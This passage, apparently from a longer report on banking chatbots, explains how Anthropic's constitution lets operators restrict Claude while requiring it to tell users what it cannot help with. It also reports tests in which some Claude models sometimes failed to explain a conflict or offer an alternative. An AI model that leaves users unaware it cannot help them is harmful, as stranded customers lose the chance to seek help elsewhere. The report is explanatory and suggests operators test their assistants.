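A bank that uses someone else's language model also has to consider the developer's rules. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It lets operators restrict what Claude helps with, but not turn Claude against its users. Whatever the operator instructs, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look for help elsewhere.

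For a customer with no remaining options, the constitution's principle is in one way more useful than either law, because the customer doesn't have to ask for a person before learning that the assistant can't help. Even if a bank tells Claude to discuss only its standard login methods, Claude should still tell this customer that none of them will work. But if the bank hasn't connected the assistant to a support queue or an employee, the customer learns only that they must look elsewhere. The principle also doesn't prevent honest mistakes, such as suggesting the authenticator app without realising that it was on the stolen phone.

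The constitution states what Anthropic intends, but models don't always behave that way. In the tests by Song and colleagues described earlier, even Claude Opus 5 sometimes failed to explain a conflict and offer an alternative, and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed far more often. The choice of model can therefore matter a great deal, even among models from the same company. Those tests didn't involve a bank restricting what the model could say, so they don't measure compliance with this particular promise. An operator that relies on the promise should test its own assistant with a customer who has no options left, under the same instructions it uses with real customers.
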